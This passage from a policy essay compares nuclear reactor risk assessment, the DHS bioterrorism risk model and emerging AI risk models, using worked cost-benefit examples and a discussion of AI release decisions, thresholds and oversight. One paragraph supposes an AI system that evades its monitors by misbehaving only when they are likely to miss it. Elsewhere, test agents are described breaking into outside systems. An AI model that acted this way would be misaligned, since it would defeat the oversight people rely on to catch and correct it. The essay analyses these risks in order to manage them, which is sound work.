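Even so, PRA changed decisions. The clearest case is a 1988 rule that requires plants to cope for a set time without alternating-current power from either the grid or their own generators. Older rules had not required companies to plan for losing both at once. Rasmussen's team had pointed to this danger in 1975. By 1985 the NRC was also crediting PRA with exposing weaknesses specific to individual plants, which companies fixed with cheap changes to procedures and small changes to equipment. In 1988 it asked companies to look for such weaknesses at every plant.

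The NRC's 1995 policy statement called for more use of PRA "in all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data allowed. Using PRA more could loosen rules as well as tighten them. Under a 1998 guide, a company that wants to change the terms of its licence can calculate how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage. The NRC generally treats an increase of less than one in a million a year as very small, and does not normally accept one above 10 in a million. Suppose the plant in the example already had the third generator and asked to retire it. The increase would be about 4 in a million if the other two failed independently, which the NRC might allow, but about 18 in a million if their failures shared causes, which it normally would not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* adds that the NRC also uses PRA studies to decide when to send a special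 inspection team and how severely to grade a violation.

Reactor PRA therefore reaches "difference", the highest level on the scale of influence, although it did not replace the older approach. The first repairs after Three Mile Island followed traditional engineering rules, and the NRC says it is keeping many of those rules while it gradually introduces risk-based ones.

### An event tree for terrorists

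In April 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on research and preparedness. DHS finished the first one, which covered 28 germs and toxins, in 2006. DHS said it had based the assessment partly on an NRC study of five nuclear reactors.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the department's method, an event tree with 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through its choice of target and weapon, to whether anyone detects the release. Experts supplied a range of probabilities for each branch. For each of the 28 biological agents, a Monte Carlo simulation drew 500 sets of values and combined them with separate models of how many people would die. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 scenarios. The main output was a ranking of the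 agents by expected deaths, with the deaths scaled to sum to 1.

DHS had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the work. In 2008 the review committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that the tree treated a terrorist's choices like equipment failures, although a terrorist, unlike equipment, can study the defences and plan around them.

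In another made-up example, terrorists can use weapon A, which would kill 1,000 people, or weapon B, which would kill 800. Experts estimate a 60% chance that the terrorists will choose A. The government is considering a medicine that would reduce weapon A's death toll to 100.

| How the model treats the choice of weapon | Expected deaths per attack without the medicine | With the medicine | Lives saved |
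|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60% for A | 920 | 380 | 540 |
| Attackers pick whichever kills more | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

If the chance of an attack is 1% each year and a life is valued at $10 million, the medicine is worth $54 million a year in the event tree but only $20 million if the attackers adapt. A programme costing $30 million would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only if the attackers did not adapt.

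The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* says risk models should calculate the attacker's choice, and it describes several ways to do this. In one, the government invests in defences, attackers observe them and choose the most damaging option left, and the government responds with whatever it has in place.

Another problem was that the model scaled its results to show only each agent's share of the total risk. An official could see that one agent made up, say, 30% of the total, but not whether the total was ten deaths a year or 10,000. Shares are enough to rank research projects, but not to decide how much to spend, because a break-even calculation requires the actual size of the risk. The committee also thought the model was needlessly complicated. Experts had to give a range around every probability even though only the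 average affected the result, and the models of contagion required data that did not exist.

### The department's reply

DHS (2008) rejected the advice to stop using the assessment. In a technical review of the committee's draft, it found that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, and said that this error had not affected the results. It also said the committee had examined a disease model planned for the next edition instead of the one used for the 2006 results. White House staff had told the committee that relative rankings were useful to them, and DHS could easily remove the scaling.

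On adaptive opponents, DHS replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It added that a model in which attackers always choose the deadliest option assumes they have forecasting skills that the US government lacks. This second point is fair, because if the terrorists in the example wrongly believed that B was deadlier, they would use it either way and the medicine would save nobody. But the 60% still can't be treated as fixed, because the analysts gave it for a world without the medicine. They would have to give a new figure for every defence under consideration.

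Some of the committee's arguments were weaker. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), who had served on the committee, wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that an event tree would have made the attacks of September 11 look insignificant, because it would have multiplied the deaths by a string of small probabilities. Any single plot is unlikely in advance, but an event tree adds up the risk from all of them. Parnell and colleagues also said that the updated assessment of 2008 did not change their conclusions.

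DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions of its risk assessments, which it kept producing, but their influence was uneven. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), an audit for Congress, examined 12 plans for responding to such attacks. DHS had used its risk assessments directly in two plans, because planners thought the assessments were more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions, and indirectly in another seven. GAO also reported that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments since 2004.

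A DHS laboratory later put the bioterrorism assessment to steadier use in planning research. It looks for agents that strongly affect the estimated consequences but have very uncertain data, and plans some of its experiments around them. A later GAO report credits this work with updating the data on eight agents since 2010. The method is close to a value-of-information calculation, but the laboratory looks for findings that would improve the assessment rather than ones that would change a decision about defence.

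### Why the two records differ

| | Reactor PRA | Bioterrorism assessment | AI risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the parts | Failure records for pumps, valves and generators | Mostly expert judgement, with few past attacks | Test results that date quickly; good incident records only for common crimes |
| Opponents who adapt | None in the accident models | Terrorists | Criminals, terrorists and possibly the AI system |
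| Power over users | The NRC can refuse or change a licence | Other agencies could ignore the results | The EU can order a recall; the main US accord is voluntary |
| Revision | Major updates, plus studies of each plant | Every two years from 2006 | Few models have had a second edition |
| Event that prompted adoption | Three Mile Island, four years after the model | Anthrax attacks of 2001, before the model | None so far |

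The quality of the new data explains the difference better than revision alone, since DHS updated its assessment too. Paté-Cornell notes that the first designers of nuclear power plants could draw on the navy's experience with submarine reactors. Later the NRC could learn from near misses. For a 1982 study, analysts screened 19,400 reports from plants and found 52 events in 11 years that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. DHS had no comparable set of failed attacks to learn from.

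Timing also mattered, because the accident at Three Mile Island happened after the forecast was published and so tested it. The anthrax attacks gave the government a reason to commission a model, but they happened before the model existed and could not vindicate it.

Reactor owners also had a reason to take part, because a company could get a change to its licence by bringing the NRC a good calculation. DHS had nothing similar to offer the agencies it hoped would use its results. According to GAO, DHS had no written procedures for developing the assessments with those agencies, and health officials wanted more involvement. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

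### Is AI where nuclear safety was before 1975?

SaferAI argues that AI risk management now resembles nuclear safety before WASH-1400, because it is mostly qualitative and needs a first, imperfect set of numbers that others can criticise and improve. The comparison partly holds. A capability threshold works much like a design basis accident, because a developer checks a system against a fixed standard without calculating how often harm would follow. Lewis's complaint about common causes also applies to AI risk models that treat their inputs as independent.

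In other ways AI is further behind. Before 1975 American regulators could already refuse to license a reactor, and every reactor had to pass engineering tests regardless of how likely an accident was thought to be. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, acknowledge that AI has no good equivalent of those tests. Engineers build a reactor from parts they understand, while developers train an AI system on data and have no complete description of how the result works. A reactor also runs for decades, so its failure records stay relevant much longer than an AI system's.

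SaferAI's cyber models, like GovAI's bioterrorism model, resemble the DHS assessment more than WASH-1400 because they model people who intend harm and take those people's behaviour as an input. If a company blocks one method of attack, some criminals will switch to another, and in cybercrime, at least, analysts can observe this. A model that counts every blocked attempt as an attack prevented will therefore overstate the safeguard's benefit.

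The nuclear comparison suits accidents much better. Suppose a developer leaves one test in 200 connected to the internet by mistake, the AI agent breaks into an outside system in 10% of those tests, and monitoring misses the break-in 20% of the time. The chance of an undetected break-in is 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 10,000 tests. A company that runs 50,000 tests a year should expect five. Within a year or two, it could compare that estimate with the break-ins it had later discovered, whereas the same check for a reactor fleet would take centuries.

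An AI system that works against its own safeguards fits neither pattern. Its developer would call the result an accident, but the system might respond to defences as a terrorist would. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad behaviour should together miss 1% if they fail independently. But if the system can tell when both are likely to miss, and misbehaves only then, they could together miss close to 100%. SaferAI's researchers accept that the nuclear comparison does not hold for loss of control, and are taking a more qualitative approach to that risk.

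## What would make an AI risk model useful for a decision?

When a power company asks to retire a backup generator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows what it has to decide and roughly how much added risk would lead it to refuse. Most builders of AI risk models have instead started with a danger, estimated its probability, and left readers to work out which decision the estimate might affect.

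A comparable choice for an AI developer is whether to release a finished system now or hold it back for three months to add safeguards. Suppose the delay costs $10 billion, counting the developer's lost income and what customers lose by waiting, and the safeguards would halve the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The delay then breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without the safeguards is 0.2%.

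### What an estimate is worth

The developer's advisers think there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected loss that remains, in billions of dollars.

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| Delay | 15 | 60 | 24 |
| Learn the risk, then choose | 10 | 60 | 20 |

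Without more information, the developer should delay, at an expected cost of $24 billion. A study that revealed the true risk beforehand would let the developer release the system in the first case and delay in the second, lowering the expected cost to $20 billion. The value of that information is therefore $4 billion.

If the advisers instead agree that the risk is between 3% and 10%, learning the exact figure would not change the decision, because delay is the better choice across the whole range.

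A real study could also be wrong. A study that correctly distinguished the 0.1% case from the 1% case 90% of the time would be worth $2.8 billion, but at 70% accuracy it would be worth only $0.4 billion. At 60% it would be worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave the average risk at 0.23%, and the developer would still delay. The study also has to finish before the decision. If the developer must delay its system for three months to get the result, it might as well spend those months adding the safeguards.

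These figures count the whole $10 trillion in damage, but a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that. If the company bears the full cost of the delay, its break-even probability is 2%. It would release the system whether the risk was 0.1% or 1%, so a study worth $4 billion to society is worth nothing to the company. Legal liability narrows this gap but can't close it, because the company can't pay $10 trillion. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough on its own.

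### A limit set in advance

The main reason to set a risk threshold before estimating the risk is that a company that has already seen its estimate can choose a threshold it passes. Aviation regulators apply the same limit on catastrophic failures to every new design, so manufacturers can't choose their own.

Current risk estimates are probably too unreliable for a regulator to compare each AI system's estimated risk directly with such a limit. Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic with a capable AI system, for example, ranged from 0.15% to almost 13%. A regulator could instead work backwards from the limit to a test result that a developer can observe.

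Suppose governments want to keep the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic below 0.3%. In Righetti's model, the chance reaches that level when the share of science and engineering graduates who can make the virus in a laboratory rises from 1% to about 5%, if AI changes nothing else. The capability threshold would then be a 5% success rate in a laboratory trial. If easier attacks also made graduates twice as willing to try, as Righetti assumes, the threshold would be just under 3%.

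If none of 60 participants succeeded, a developer could be 95% confident that the success rate was below 5%. But the tasks would have to be as hard as the real work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices completed three virus-related tasks with only the internet, so the success rate on those tasks would have exceeded a 5% limit even without AI.

This approach still relies on a capability threshold, but gives a reason for setting it at a particular level. Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds for cyberattacks are typically not based on a specific threat model. Companies also handle the risk differently. Amazon's threshold concerned helping a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments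 set out to agree on when AI risks become severe, but by January 2026 nobody had published a set of thresholds that everyone accepted.

Companies know their own systems best, but they benefit from a loose limit on risk. Touzet and colleagues leave the limit to policymakers, because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to tolerate. A government can also limit the total risk from the industry. If five companies each keep their yearly risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1%, the combined yearly risk is about 0.5%.

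The main objection to a fixed limit on risk is that it ignores costs and benefits. A developer slightly above the limit might have to spend billions to get under it, while one slightly below has no reason to buy another safeguard, however cheap. Regulators could fix the second problem by requiring developers below the limit to keep adding safeguards that cost less than the harm they prevent. The problem of very expensive compliance is harder to fix, because if regulators relax the limit whenever meeting it is expensive, developers have a reason to exaggerate the expense.

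### Inputs that incidents can correct

Developers can measure some of the events that would come before a catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with data from incidents, new tests and attempts to break the safeguards.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its AI agents will break into outside systems about once a year during tests, and a 20% chance that they will do so about five times a year. If four break-ins happen in the first year, the probability of the higher rate rises to 74%. If none happen, and the developer would have noticed any that did, that probability falls below 1%.

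Incidents can also correct assumptions about attackers. In early 2025, according to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. SaferAI's cyber models include the number of attempts per attacker. This case is evidence that one low-skilled attacker can make many attempts, but much weaker evidence of how many criminals work at that pace. To estimate that, analysts would need reports of ordinary incidents as well as the striking ones that companies choose to publish.

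Even when small incidents are frequent, a developer can't infer from them how often one would grow into a disaster. That estimate will rest on judgement for a long time, so the developer should decide in advance what it will do if incidents reach a given number. Otherwise it can explain away each one.

### A broad survey of risks

A company could measure a few inputs carefully and still miss a danger it never thought to model. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept less depth in return for broader coverage. Their method, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, takes the probabilistic risk assessment that engineers use for reactors and adapts it to AI systems, which may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

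Assessors therefore work from a catalogue of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it can connect to and which parts of society it could harm. For each entry that they examine, they:

1. Assume that this one feature is as strong as it could plausibly be, hold the others constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from a system that does something dangerous well and from one that does something useful badly.
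2. Trace the steps to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, careless developers misuse a system that writes code, self-copying programs exploit the resulting flaws, and the damage spreads across critical infrastructure until it affects the economy.
3. Choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and log the evidence, the assumptions and how much the result depends on them.
4. Compare estimates with other assessors and revise them.

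A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. The wide bands are meant to avoid false precision, and they are enough for some decisions. Suppose the likelihood is between 0.1% and 1% and the loss is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. The expected loss is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so halving it is worth between $0.5 billion and $50 billion. A safeguard that does this is clearly worth buying at $100 million and clearly too expensive at $100 billion. The cost of the $10 billion delay falls within that range, so the developer would need a more detailed model of that one risk.

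Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a sensible way to decide which risks deserve a better model. The totals on the report card need more caution, because the categories deliberately overlap, so an assessor could count the same attack twice. The method also leaves others to set the acceptance criteria that a decision-maker would use to judge the estimates.

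### When the models disagree

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates for risks that analysts can model, and scenarios for those where the error bars would be unacceptably large. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, uses both. Analysts run each option through many models or scenarios, without trying to agree on one best model, and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them.

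Suppose the developer has a third option: releasing the system only to vetted customers for the first three months. This costs $5 billion and removes 40% of the risk. In a third scenario, a competitor releases a similar system without safeguards, so the risk is 1% whatever the developer does. The table again shows the cost of each option plus the expected loss, in billions of dollars.

| | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 1% and a competitor releases anyway | Largest gap from the cheapest option |
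|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 10 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Release to vetted customers | 11 | 65 | 105 | 5 |
| Delay for three months | 15 | 60 | 110 | 10 |

The limited release is never the cheapest option, but it is at most $5 billion worse than the cheapest. A developer that planned only for the most likely scenario, a risk of 0.1%, would release to everyone, and could be $40 billion worse off if that scenario was wrong.

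People also need to agree on much less. If they leave the competitor out, the limited release has the lowest expected cost for anyone who puts the chance of the 1% scenario between about 3% and 44%. A sceptic at one end of that range and a worried expert at the other can support the same policy even though they disagree about the probability.

The result depends on which scenarios the analysts include. If they add one in which the risk is 10%, the limited release costs $605 billion and the delay $510 billion. The limited release can now be $95 billion worse than the best option, while the delay is still never more than $10 billion worse. An analyst who picks the option whose largest gap is smallest would switch to the delay, even if nobody thought the new scenario was at all likely.

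Careful users of the method therefore look for the point where an option stops being the best, then ask how plausible it is that the true value is past that point. In this example, if we leave out the competitor, the delay becomes better than the limited release when the risk is above 0.5%. The developer can then ask its experts whether the risk is above 0.5%, which may be much easier for them to answer than what the risk is.

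Robust decision making works better than relying on a single best estimate when experts can't agree on the odds, a wrong choice could do serious harm, and some option limits the damage or can be changed later. It adds little when one option is best in every serious model, as the delay was for risks between 3% and 10%. It can also make people too cautious when the data is good. An insurer with records of a million car accidents should price its policies from those records rather than give a very unlikely scenario the same attention as a common one.

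### Numbers tuned to permit a release

The more a release depends on a number, the more reason people have to adjust that number. Suppose a model multiplies six factors and gives a risk of 0.6%. An analyst who lowers each factor by 20% reduces the result by 74%, to about 0.16%, which is below the break-even probability of 0.2%. When experts' estimates of each factor span a tenfold range, none of those changes would look dishonest.

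A company could also meet a risk limit of 0.1% by splitting one danger into ten scenarios of 0.09% each and comparing each one with the limit separately, although together they come to almost 0.9%. It could report the median when the average would exceed the limit, or keep revising the model after each bad result and stop after the first good one.

There is little direct evidence that companies tune risk models in this way, partly because few have numerical limits to aim for. But they control most of what outsiders see. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that in the company's lengthy risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

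Ratings in words don't solve the problem, because reviewers can't recalculate them. If the company has to record its assumptions, as in the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, reviewers can substitute their own figures and see which ones change the decision. A regulator could also require the company to commit to its method before testing starts, and could use the reviewers' estimate wherever it is higher than the company's.

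Fixed rules provide further protection. If test agents are banned from connecting to the internet, for example, a developer can't satisfy the ban by lowering a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed rules. Such rules are much harder to write for an AI system's own behaviour, so for now they mostly have to cover its surroundings, such as networks and access.

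Together, these measures would make tuning harder to hide, but a determined company could still skew its estimates. That is a good reason not to make the company's own model the only check before a system's release, but a weaker reason to do without models, since a company can also justify releasing a dangerous system with a vague argument.

### Who checks, and who has to respond?

The companies that signed the White House accord are to hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and could gain from stricter standards for its competitors.

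A proposed framework for governing frontier AI relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. In its comments on the framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. Government assessors wouldn't need to please a client, but the government would have to recruit people who could otherwise work for the companies they assess.

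The same proposal shows how a compulsory assessment can have little effect. A US government centre called CAISI would have to evaluate each system before release, but it couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. A developer whose system might fail the evaluation would therefore benefit if CAISI were understaffed.

The opposite problem arises when officials can stop a release but have not said what would make them do so. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, officials are already making decisions that a risk model could inform. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which risks to model or how low an estimate has to be. Published criteria would also let a court or Congress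 check whether officials treat companies alike.

### Two openings

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on safety could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), which outlines legislation, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is also a good reason for models to compare actions instead of calculating one overall probability.

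*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes proposed rules that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Other provisions would place outside evaluators inside companies and limit how quickly AI could improve itself.

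This would give risk models a specific decision to inform and an authority with the power to refuse, both of which they have mostly lacked. Anthropic (2026) had proposed a similar arrangement in June, in which developers would answer to an agency that could act on their test results. Lawmakers or the agency would still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

A company saves the most money by stopping before training starts, but an assessment at that point has to rest on forecasts of what the system will be able to do. Once training is finished, tests can replace those forecasts, but by then the company has paid for the system and has more reason to release it. A law that required an assessment at both points could also require the company to state, before training, which test results would make it stop.

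Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models. The wait is useful mainly if the company learns something in that time that could lead it to hold the model back. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A risk model could have informed that choice by estimating how much risk two months of work would remove and the downsides of the delay.

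The prospects for legislation are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for the idea outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the Trump administration would veto any regulation that passed.

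The White House accord offers an earlier but weaker opportunity because, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it leaves developers to regulate themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six companies agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

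The companies could still use the January standards to set limits that others can check. For example, each could write down how many times it expects its agents to break into outside systems during 2027, how many of those break-ins it expects to miss at first, and how many would lead it to suspend a type of test. Its auditor and board could compare those figures with the record a year later. A close match would be evidence only about accidents in testing. The company's estimate of how much its systems help terrorists could still be badly wrong.
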